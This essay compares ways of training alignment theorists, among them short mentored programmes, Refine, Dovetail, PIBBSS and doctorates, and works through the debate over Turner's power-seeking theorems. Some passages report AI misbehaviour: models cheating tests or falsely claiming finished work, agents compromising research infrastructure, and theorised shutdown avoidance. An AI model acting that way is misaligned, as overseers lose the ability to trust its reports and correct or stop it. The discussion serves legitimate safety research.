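Most programmes that train alignment theorists last about three months, whereas a mathematics department has several years to find out whether a student can do research. The programmes pay newcomers to work on a problem with an experienced researcher, and often accept people who have never worked on AI safety. Other newcomers learn through a doctorate or study independently on a grant.

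### Refine, an early attempt

In 2022 Adam Shimi, who had distinguished conceptual from applied alignment research the year before, wrote in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* that beginners in conceptual research could expect very little feedback. Established researchers got little feedback on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post and discuss their work, and newcomers got almost none. People mostly got criticism by asking other researchers, and beginners usually didn't know any.

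Shimi set up Refine, an incubator at the AI company Conjecture, to produce researchers with their own radically different agendas. The five participants began with a week of reading, discussion and exercises on how knowledge advances, then published blog posts. Shimi first pushed them to generate and improve ideas, and left making those ideas clear to outsiders for later.

In his retrospective, *What I Learned Running Refine*, he wrote that none of the five had met his original goal. He thought they had all learned a great deal about the alignment problem, but he blamed himself for several mistakes. He had advertised on websites and chat groups where people already thought alike, so he had no chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist. He also wished he had started with a tour of existing research and spent more time early on finding gaps in the participants' understanding of the problem.

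Shimi closed Refine after one cohort. MATS, a larger programme, had begun to train conceptual researchers, and he had come to doubt his goal of training people to find new directions. He thought it left the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to somebody else. The goal was also extremely ambitious, since plenty of people finish a doctorate without a research agenda of their own.

### Three months with a mentor

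MATS now has a theory track, which in autumn 2026 runs for ten weeks from 28 September. Each mentor decides how to supervise fellows. Abram Demski works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, and asks when one learning system can justifiably trust another. By default he meets each fellow for an hour a week and holds a two-hour group meeting. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley that tries to explain mathematically what neural networks do, see their mentor for at least an hour a week and often two or three. They also spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning what those researchers do. Another mentor, who studies how agents model, threaten and merge with each other, comes in about two days a week.

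Demski writes that an applicant's fit is roughly proportional to "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". Someone with little mathematics would struggle to produce or check proofs, and someone with no philosophy might not see which assumptions and theorems are useful. He can't mean the formula strictly, since he would still consider people with almost none of one skill and a lot of the other.

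Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a research programme that applies the mathematics of learning to alignment, offered to mentor people in summer 2026 through the PIBBSS Fellowship. She asked for experience proving original theorems, so her typical applicant is already a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher. Dovetail, a small, mostly remote agent foundations group, takes anyone from keen undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers. According to *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship*, Dovetail's leaders planned two to five meetings a week because the research problems take a long time to explain.

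| Route | Length | Who sets the problem | What the newcomer produces | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, with Demski | 10 weeks | Demski and the fellow, by about week two | A paper, report, conceptual write-up or formal result | An extension from December |
| MATS, at ARC | 10 weeks | The mentor and the fellow, guided by ARC's goals | The same, often from several projects | An extension from December |
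| PIBBSS, with Kosoy | 3 months | The fellow, from Kosoy's list | A more rigorous account of one of her existing ideas, posted on the Alignment Forum | For exceptional fellows, possibly a paid fellowship with her group, CORAL |
| Dovetail | 10 weeks | The fellow and the leaders, during the application | A write-up | Up to a year of full-time work |

MATS fellows also have to show their work to people other than their mentor. According to *Applying to MATS*, past fellows wrote a research plan or project proposal and presented a poster at a symposium at the end. MATS's *Summer 2026* says that roughly 80% of fellows who applied for an extension in recent cohorts were accepted, though fellows whose projects went badly may not have applied.

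The organisation behind PIBBSS now calls itself Principles of Intelligence. It recruits people from subjects such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy, and pairs them with mentors. According to *Apply to the Inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship*, applicants for the organisation's next round, in Cape Town from November 2026, don't need a project in mind, and staff help them develop one during the interviews.

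Iliad, a related organisation for applied mathematics, separates teaching from research. Its Intensives are taught courses of three or four weeks that cover all of technical alignment, and its Fellowship is about three months of research with a mentor. *Announcing Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* states that Iliad selects people by estimated mathematical strength. Both programmes grew out of a six-week residency that Iliad and PIBBSS advertised in 2025, which no longer exists in that form. Iliad has since added three more Fellowship cohorts that start between October and December 2026. *Announcing Iliad's New 2026 Fellowships* justifies the addition by arguing that very powerful AI may arrive soon, so people should enter the field as soon as possible.

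### A project on world models

One Dovetail project can be followed from the advertisement to the final talk. Dovetail listed sample problems in its 2025 advertisement, including one that started from a theorem by Jonathan Richens and colleagues. They had proved that an agent able to achieve every goal in a certain large set must contain enough information for someone to reconstruct its whole environment, so the agent must have a model of its world even if nobody designed it to have one.

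Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp 70% of the time, and an observer wants to learn this rate by watching an agent. The observer lets the agent choose between two goals for the next ten presses, having the lamp light at most *k* times or having it light more than *k* times. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. When *k* is 6, it picks "more than 6", which has a 65% chance, and when *k* is 7, it picks "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. The observer sees the agent switch between 6 and 7 and concludes that the lamp lights about 70% of the time. More presses would give a more precise estimate.

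Few people would give an agent goals like these, so Dovetail asked for a more plausible set of goals that would lead to the same conclusion.

Dovetail's applicants had a short interview, then an hour-long one in which they and the leaders came up with possible projects. Dovetail then paid them £200 to spend six to ten hours writing a proposal, which they discussed in another interview. Santiago Cifuentes joined in November 2025. He wanted to extend earlier results about which agents contain world models, including the theorem by Richens and colleagues, and to define a world model more generally.

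By the end he had a result to present. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion* announces a talk in which he would show that general agents contain world models even if they are non-deterministic and can't observe everything. In the lamp example, a single choice may be a fluke if the agent sometimes chooses at random, and the agent may not know whether it has achieved its goal if it can't always see the lamp. The advertisement was for work on different goals, but Cifuentes instead relaxed the assumptions about the agent and what it can see.

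Dovetail's two leaders judge the proposal, check in with fellows one-on-one, and decide whether to keep them on. That decision depends partly on how well a fellow's skills and interests fit the group's research, and partly on cultural fit. Dovetail's terms don't mention an outside examiner, but the final talks are open to anyone, so strangers can raise objections.

Alex Altair, who founded Dovetail, acknowledged his limits as a judge in *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, which covers an earlier cohort. He couldn't keep up with the technical details of four separate projects, even though he had suggested some of them, and he had not produced a result of his own in three years of research. He wished he had asked the fellows to present their projects to each other after a few weeks and had put more of them on the same problem.

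### What theory fellows have produced

Altair's report is also the most detailed account of what a group of theory fellows produced. He received 14 applications and ended up with four fellows, one of whom he had already worked with. In about the first three months, they did about 1,000 hours of paid work and published eight main posts. Four explained existing research, two contained small original results, and two set out opinions that nobody had yet formalised.

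The group wrote no papers because Altair didn't think it had any results worth a paper. He thinks an empirical project can produce a paper in three months because the researchers can train a small model, run an experiment and report whatever happens. In agent foundations, his fellows spent most of that time learning the background. He admits that other people have produced similar theoretical results in three months, so part of the problem may have been his own lack of skill.

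Larger programmes publish better figures, but they don't report theory separately. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 fellows over four years, more than 150 papers, and about 80% of alumni working in AI safety or security, across all tracks, so most of the papers could be empirical. Some theory fellows do publish, and MATS lists one paper that extends a way of drawing games as diagrams to players who don't start from shared beliefs about each other, and proves that such games have equilibria.

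Anthropic reports that over 65% of the more than 200 people in its fellowship have published work from it. The fellowship's listed projects are largely empirical, and nobody seems to have calculated a comparable rate for theorists. When a reader asked Shimi in 2022 for statistics on programmes that train conceptual researchers, he didn't know of any.

### Groups, grants and doctorates

The best-known group for agent foundations has mostly closed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began to concentrate on this work in 2013 but parted ways with its Agent Foundations team in 2024, as *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports. Its leaders considered keeping the team as an independent group under MIRI's legal sponsorship but decided against it. A MIRI employee explained in the comments that the leaders collectively didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting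 it themselves, though the employee personally thought it did more good than harm.

Supporters of the team then tried to create a new home for it, called AFFINE, but it raised relatively little money, and former members had to apply for funding separately. MIRI still does some technical research. A copy of its staff page on Longterm Wiki, apparently from spring 2026, lists Sam Eisenstat and Benya Fallenstein under "Research". Newcomers who want to learn from an established group now have a clearer way into ARC through MATS, or into Kosoy's group through PIBBSS.

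Some people arrange their own apprenticeships. A former communications manager at MIRI began full-time alignment work in January 2026 with John Wentworth, who studies whether different minds tend to form the same abstractions. A few hours of explanation from Wentworth gave the newcomer about a week of material to work through. Much of it existed only in Wentworth's head, so part of the newcomer's job was to write it down, which the newcomer thought might also expose mistakes. The arrangement had no fixed end, and the newcomer was still waiting to hear about a grant.

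A doctorate is the slowest route. Few universities have specialists in conceptual alignment research, so students often work in a related subject and get outside support for connecting it to AI safety. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists Kiriaki Fragkia, who studies machine learning theory and game theory at Carnegie Mellon University. She is interested in how advanced AI systems will affect learning and decisions when many agents interact. Her university supervisor, Maria-Florina Balcan, guides the research, and Fragkia will have to satisfy a thesis committee like any other doctoral student.

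### Where theorists get criticism

After leaving a programme, theorists still get much of their criticism from comments on the Alignment Forum and its sister site, LessWrong. Comments can arrive within hours from whoever is most interested. But *An Alignment Journal*, which sets out plans for a new journal, describes this feedback as very uneven, with little deep expert review except for the most popular work.

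Academic journals haven't filled the gap. According to Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, some academics consider alignment work sloppy and uninformed by earlier research, while some alignment researchers think academics are slow and avoid the hard problems. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel find substantial truth in both complaints. They helped run a 2024 conference on the mathematics of alignment, with about 120 people, and took more than eight months to publish nine papers from it. They randomly assigned each person who submitted a paper two to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise.

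For the 2025 conference, the organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. They also offered one reviewer of each accepted paper another $100 to write a "reviewer abstract", a summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses for people deciding whether to read it. The conference continued in 2026 as a five-day meeting where participants propose and lead their own sessions.

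The same people have now started a permanent journal, *The Alignment Journal*. It lists eight senior editors, including Kosoy, and its advisers include Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. Authors have so far needed an invitation to submit, but the editors plan to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. They want claims that would still matter if any particular AI model disappeared, such as theorems, or conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". They also welcome counterexamples and failed attempts at formalisation, provided the author can explain the failure, so a beginner whose project failed for an interesting reason might still have something to publish.

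Reviewers should earn much more than they did at the conference. Under a provisional scale, a reviewer would earn $600 for an ordinary review of a 20-page paper delivered within three weeks, and $1,500 for an excellent one delivered within two weeks if they also wrote the abstract.

Philosophers' prospects are less clear. The journal's list of topics includes moral philosophy, but Riedel, one of its two managing editors, warned while the scope was still under discussion that a new technical journal takes a risk by including subjects with less objective criteria. Even a slight appearance of softness could damage its reputation at the start. The journal also needs to find a good editor for a subject before it can review papers in that subject properly.

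### Public money

Private donors paid for much of the early training in alignment theory. Altair's first Dovetail cohort, for example, ran on a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, and he paid the fellows $25 an hour. Later rounds have received money from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body, and the 2025 round offered fellows the equivalent of £36,000 a year. When Dovetail recruited again in April 2026, the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) circulated an advertisement that asked for strong mathematical ability but did not require experience in AI safety.

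The British government's AI Security Institute offers much larger sums through its Alignment Project. Boston University's announcement *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board for AI Security Institute's Alignment* (2025) describes grants of up to £1 million and computing power worth up to £5 million. The project is open to disciplines from computer science to cognitive science, so theorists compete with people who run experiments. Its advisers include Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, both theoretical computer scientists, which should help applicants whose main result is a proof.

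## Which conditions of doctoral training alignment theory lacks

Grants can pay for a theorist's time, but universities took generations to build most of the conditions in which mathematics and philosophy students learn to do research. Alignment theorists have some of these conditions in part and lack others.

| Condition | What it does for a student | In alignment theory | What could stand in |
|---|---|---|---|
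| A check on correctness | Exposes bad arguments | Partly: it works for proofs, but not for whether a model fits | Paid critics, and experiments where possible |
| Problems of known difficulty | Gives a beginner something they can finish | Partly: mentors keep lists but can rarely judge difficulty | Questions that someone has already answered |
| Agreement on what counts as a solution | Shows when the work is done | Mostly lacking | A written statement, made in advance, of what would count as failure |
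| A common curriculum and examinations | Reveals gaps in knowledge | Partly: short courses, but no shared examination | A short syllabus and an oral test |
| Years with one supervisor | Leaves time for ideas to fail | Lacking | Extensions, and meetings after a programme ends |
| Independent examiners | Catch mistakes that student and supervisor share | Mostly lacking | An outside reader who can demand changes |
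| Generations of experienced supervisors | Pass on what earlier students learned | Lacking | Joint supervision with someone from an older field |
| A salary and a respectable exit | Let a student risk a hard problem | Partly: pay is short-term | Longer contracts, or a university degree |

Philosophers have never had a check as reliable as a proof, or much agreement on what counts as solving a problem. They rely instead on experienced supervisors and independent examiners, and alignment theorists are short of those too.

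### A correct theorem and a disputed model

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which addresses the fear that AI systems with very different goals would all try to stay switched on. Turner was a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and his supervisor, Prasad Tadepalli, co-wrote the paper, according to the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021). Turner recalls on his website, TurnTrout, that he spent two years developing the theory. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, chose the paper for a spotlight talk.

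The paper describes an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. Roughly, a state's power is how well an agent could do from there on, averaged over the rewards it might have:

Power(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward in state *s*, and *V*\* is the total reward from the best plan that starts there. *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each step relative to the one before, and E is the average over possible rewards. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward in the current state, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite as *γ* approaches 1.

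Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or go through a door and settle permanently in one of two rooms. The reward for each final state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such reward, while the doorway has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two. Now suppose the agent cares only about where it ends up, and values the three final states at 3, 2 and 1 in some order. In four of the six possible orders, one of the rooms is best, so the agent goes through the door. With nine rooms, it would do so in nine-tenths of the orders. Turner and colleagues prove general results of this kind.

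Anyone with the right background can check the proofs, and checking had already exposed a flaw in an earlier version. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner softened one of his claims because both sides of an equation depended on the same variable, which made the result partly circular.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes what the theorems show about AI, not their proofs. People who cite such results usually fear that AI systems will permanently take control from humanity, but the theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. The paper that proves them only conjectures that agents will gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

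Thorstad also objects to counting the possible preference orders. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even though four other orders favour the rooms. Those four matter only if training could easily have given the agent one of them instead. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Someone with the opposite preference is possible, but he could not easily have become that person.

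His best objection is a counterexample that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 18 states and there are still two rooms, the agent will prefer Dreamland in 90% of the orders. Designers could then apparently make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, which is hard to believe. A sensible agent would presumably see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike and value them similarly. But then the number of states was a poor guide to what agents want in the original example too.

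Dreamland challenges the model roughly as Gettier's cases challenged the definition of knowledge. It meets the formal conditions, but the conclusion people wanted to draw no longer seems to follow. A defender could reply that the rooms stand for real situations, which differ in ways that matter to most goals, while the sheep-counting states don't. That is plausible, but it is a claim about the goals AI systems will have, and the theorems don't prove it. Turner and colleagues cautioned that they had not proved that superintelligent systems would seek power.

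Another objection came from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, who told Turner that studying optimal agents was misguided because no real system comes close to behaving optimally. Turner disagreed. In a post on TurnTrout he extended the results to agents that pick at random among plans that are good enough, which answers part of the objection. But he later wrote that Ngo had been right, and that failing to listen had made his work much less useful. Turner could see for himself that an equation was circular, but no calculation could have shown him that he was studying the wrong kind of agent, and neither a supervisor nor acceptance by a selective conference settled that question.

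### Problems, solutions and examinations

A mathematics supervisor who gives a student a fairly easy problem has usually seen similar ones solved. Alignment mentors can rarely say whether a question will take a month or ten years, because few people have answered a comparable one.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, suggest testing AI agents by giving them the notes and code from a completed research project and comparing how they continue the work with what people did. Mentors could give newcomers the same exercise. The newcomer would be working on a problem that somebody has solved, and the mentor would know roughly how long it took. Mentors should also include projects that failed, so that newcomers get practice at giving up.

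Agreement on what counts as a solution is harder to supply. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, call a task "crisp" if experts reliably agree on the right answer and "fuzzy" if reasonable experts may disagree. Checking a proof is crisp, while deciding what a paper implies about the safety of a future system is fuzzy. On some fuzzy tasks people are consistently wrong. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light, and gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. Physicists eventually corrected their mistake, but people who wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe may not get the chance.

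Before starting, a theorist can at least write down what would count against a model. For the power theorems, one test is whether the conclusion still holds if someone divides shutdown into many states. A mentor who asked this at the start could have found the Dreamland problem in an afternoon.

Examinations show students what they don't know and when they have read enough. On TurnTrout, Turner lists mistakes he made during his doctorate, including trying to catch up with alignment researchers who knew a great deal about physics, information theory and other subjects. He could have learned from a syllabus how much of this he needed. But nobody is sure which mathematics will matter for alignment, and a compulsory syllabus would lead everyone to make the same guess. A short syllabus that changes each year, with an oral test at the end, would be safer.

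### How many hours of supervision

The table compares estimates of the supervision in a doctorate and in a short programme. The estimates assume that a doctoral student meets the supervisor for one hour a week, 40 weeks a year, that the programme lasts ten weeks, like MATS, and that its extension lasts 26.

| Training | Weeks | Hours a week | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year doctorate | 200 | 1 | 200 |
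| Ten-week programme | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Ten-week programme with a generous mentor | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Ten-week programme and extension | 36 | 1 | 36 |

The doctorate provides 20 times as much supervision as the basic programme. This ratio overstates the gap for North American students who have no supervisor until their third year, but even they would get 120 hours from three years of meetings. The table also leaves out group meetings and written comments. Some supervisors give less than an hour a week or, as *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* points out, know little about the student's particular topic.

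A mentor could provide 200 hours of supervision in ten weeks by meeting the fellow for 20 hours a week, but this wouldn't reproduce a doctorate, because students also need time between meetings to find out which of their ideas fail. If a bad approach typically takes three months to fail, a student could try 20 of them during a five-year doctorate, while a ten-week programme would end before the first had failed. The fellow may leave still believing in it. Mentors could partly correct this by continuing to meet former fellows for only an hour a month.

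### Examiners, experienced supervisors and a way out

Thorstad did for Turner's theorems what a good external examiner does, but five years after they appeared. Someone could do this much earlier. In *Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering*, a reader describes spending a month studying Turner's work and asking him questions, aiming only to learn enough for a constructive conversation. A programme could pay someone to do the same for each long project and then try to refute it. The reader should come from outside the mentor's circle, because people who share an assumption seldom think to question it.

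This matters more because alignment theory is too young to have older supervisors. Supervisors who have watched 20 students get stuck have some idea which difficulties pass, and they learned from supervisors with similar experience. A computer scientist or mathematician can supply part of that experience, as Tadepalli did, while an alignment theorist advises on whether the work is relevant to the danger.

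If a few mentors train most newcomers, agreement among the newcomers will be weak evidence, as it was among Cohen's Oxford colleagues. Bowkis et al. describe a similar risk with AI agents, which might write ten papers that each suggest a new system is safe but all rely on the same mistaken theory of how such systems behave.

Money affects which problems people dare to attempt. A doctoral student whose problem fails can narrow it, find another or leave with a master's degree, and these options matter because so many students don't finish. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written in late 2024, describes many people who had just finished a programme such as MATS and faced a very competitive job market without a good plan. This is one writer's impression, and MATS reports that most of its alumni work in the field. Still, fellows who expect to look for a job in ten weeks have good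 reason to choose a project that is sure to produce something over a hard theoretical question that may produce nothing.

### Mathematics, philosophy or experiments

Researchers disagree about which older field alignment theory should resemble. Vanessa Kosoy wants more rigorous mathematics. Turner defended the same approach against Ngo by comparing his model to treating a cow as a sphere to work out how it rolls downhill. Once people understand the sphere, they can ask which features of a real cow matter. Ngo replied that some simple models describe a different phenomenon, and that studying them makes people understand the real one less well.

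Turner's later regret suggests that Ngo was right about that model. But mathematics also made the model easier to criticise. Thorstad could construct Dreamland only because Turner and colleagues had precisely defined a state, a reward and an option. If they had written that intelligent agents tend to want power, he would have had to argue about what they meant.

Carlsmith places conceptual alignment research nearer to philosophy, and Thorstad's paper is a good case for more philosophical criticism. Thorstad asks researchers to say what they mean by "power" and what they assume about how an agent learns its goals. The best counterargument is that philosophers' training hasn't reliably protected their judgments from irrelevant influences, so better critics may not bring the field closer to agreement. But Thorstad's objections mostly concern gaps between premises and conclusions, which philosophers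 are good at finding.

Carlsmith also thinks researchers should begin with the work that experiments or formal methods can check, and use AI systems to do much of it. They could then use the results to help automate the conceptual work safely. This plan takes advantage of the fact that alignment theorists, unlike moral philosophers and topologists, can train an artificial agent, change one thing about its training, and see what it does.

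Even an informal conversation with an AI system can provide evidence about an argument. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad concludes that advanced systems needn't misread their instructions as crudely as they do in some thought experiments.

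A model's statements about what it would do are weak evidence of how it will act. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Both models could presumably have explained why cheating is wrong. Thorstad could fairly reply that cheating on a test is very different from overthrowing humanity.

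The strongest objection to relying on experiments is that nobody can safely give a dangerous system the chance to do serious harm, which is the test that matters most. Researchers have to test weaker systems or use substitutes, such as measures of honesty, and then judge what the results imply, and that judgment is as imprecise as the original theory. Experiments can still eliminate some theories, and a theorist has no good reason to ignore a relevant experiment that is easy to run.

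### Whether theorists should take doctorates

Gleave, in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, argues that a doctorate is a strong way to learn to develop and evaluate research ideas. He thinks independent research and engineering jobs are usually much worse preparation for leading research. He doesn't recommend doctorates to most people in AI safety, because most roles call for something else. His advice draws on his own doctorate, which he enjoyed, and people who hated theirs might advise differently.

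*Why you shouldn't do a PhD* objects first to the length of doctorates, which take three to seven years depending on the country. It adds that companies and non-profits typically offer more frequent meetings and a team to learn from, and that machine learning employers care more about good work than degrees. Gleave's best reply is that many complaints about doctorates would apply to any open-ended research. A company can also give an employee a good manager without giving them a theoretical problem to work on for three years. Even the case against doctorates allows that a great mentor matters more than the kind of institution.

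Some alignment researchers also think universities reward the wrong work, because academics avoid the hard problems. Turner's doctorate gives this view some support, since a leading conference honoured work that he later judged much less useful than it could have been. But he could have chosen the same model if he had worked independently, and he would have had less help in getting the mathematics right. A student can reduce the risk by asking someone outside the university, every few months, whether the work is still relevant to alignment.

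### The objection from time

A doctorate may take too long. Someone who applies for a five-year programme in autumn 2026 will probably start in 2027 and finish in 2032. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, which the company says could also do alignment research. By its own measurements, OpenAI already has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

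The intern still depends on people. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning, and people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI is reporting on its own products, but these admissions suggest that research judgment is among the last things it has automated.

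*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship, reported stronger evidence for one kind of alignment work. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. They had up to 48 hours to repeatedly propose and test training methods. For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

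Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%. If a model started at 40 out of 100, the agents would raise its score to 91 and the humans would raise it to 52. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points, and say that their findings may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. The agents could use benchmarks to check whether a method worked. People had already decided which behaviours to measure and how, and conceptual researchers spend much of their time on questions like those.

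OpenAI may also miss its target. It says it will slow or stop development if the risk becomes unacceptable. In July 2026, it paused some training of its newest models for two weeks after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to limit progress more as agents take over the rest, and says a shortage of computing power may slow progress too.

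*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* argues that how soon powerful AI arrives matters less to the choice than people assume. A made-up example shows how this could be true. Suppose a theorist who skips the doctorate does one unit of useful work a year, while one who takes it does half a unit a year for five years and then one and a half units a year. If AI systems replace human theorists after two years, the theorist without the doctorate does 2 units and the other does 1. If that takes 20 years, they do 20 and 25. With an even chance of each, the averages are 11 and 13, so the doctorate is slightly better.

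The answer changes if work done in the two-year case is worth more than five times as much, which it might be with so little time left. It also changes if the theorist does less than about 1.23 units a year after the doctorate, instead of 1.5. Very short forecasts also count against doctorates because, as the same post concedes, the most advanced models may be the ones that matter, and they are harder to work on at a university.

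Automation could also increase the need for people with good research judgment. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train AI systems to win human approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that human reviewers are least likely to notice. Somebody will have to review the conceptual work these systems produce, and a reviewer who has never had an attractive idea fail is poorly prepared to do it. But if OpenAI meets its target, nobody applying for a doctorate now will finish in time to help, and most of the reviewers will be people already in the field.
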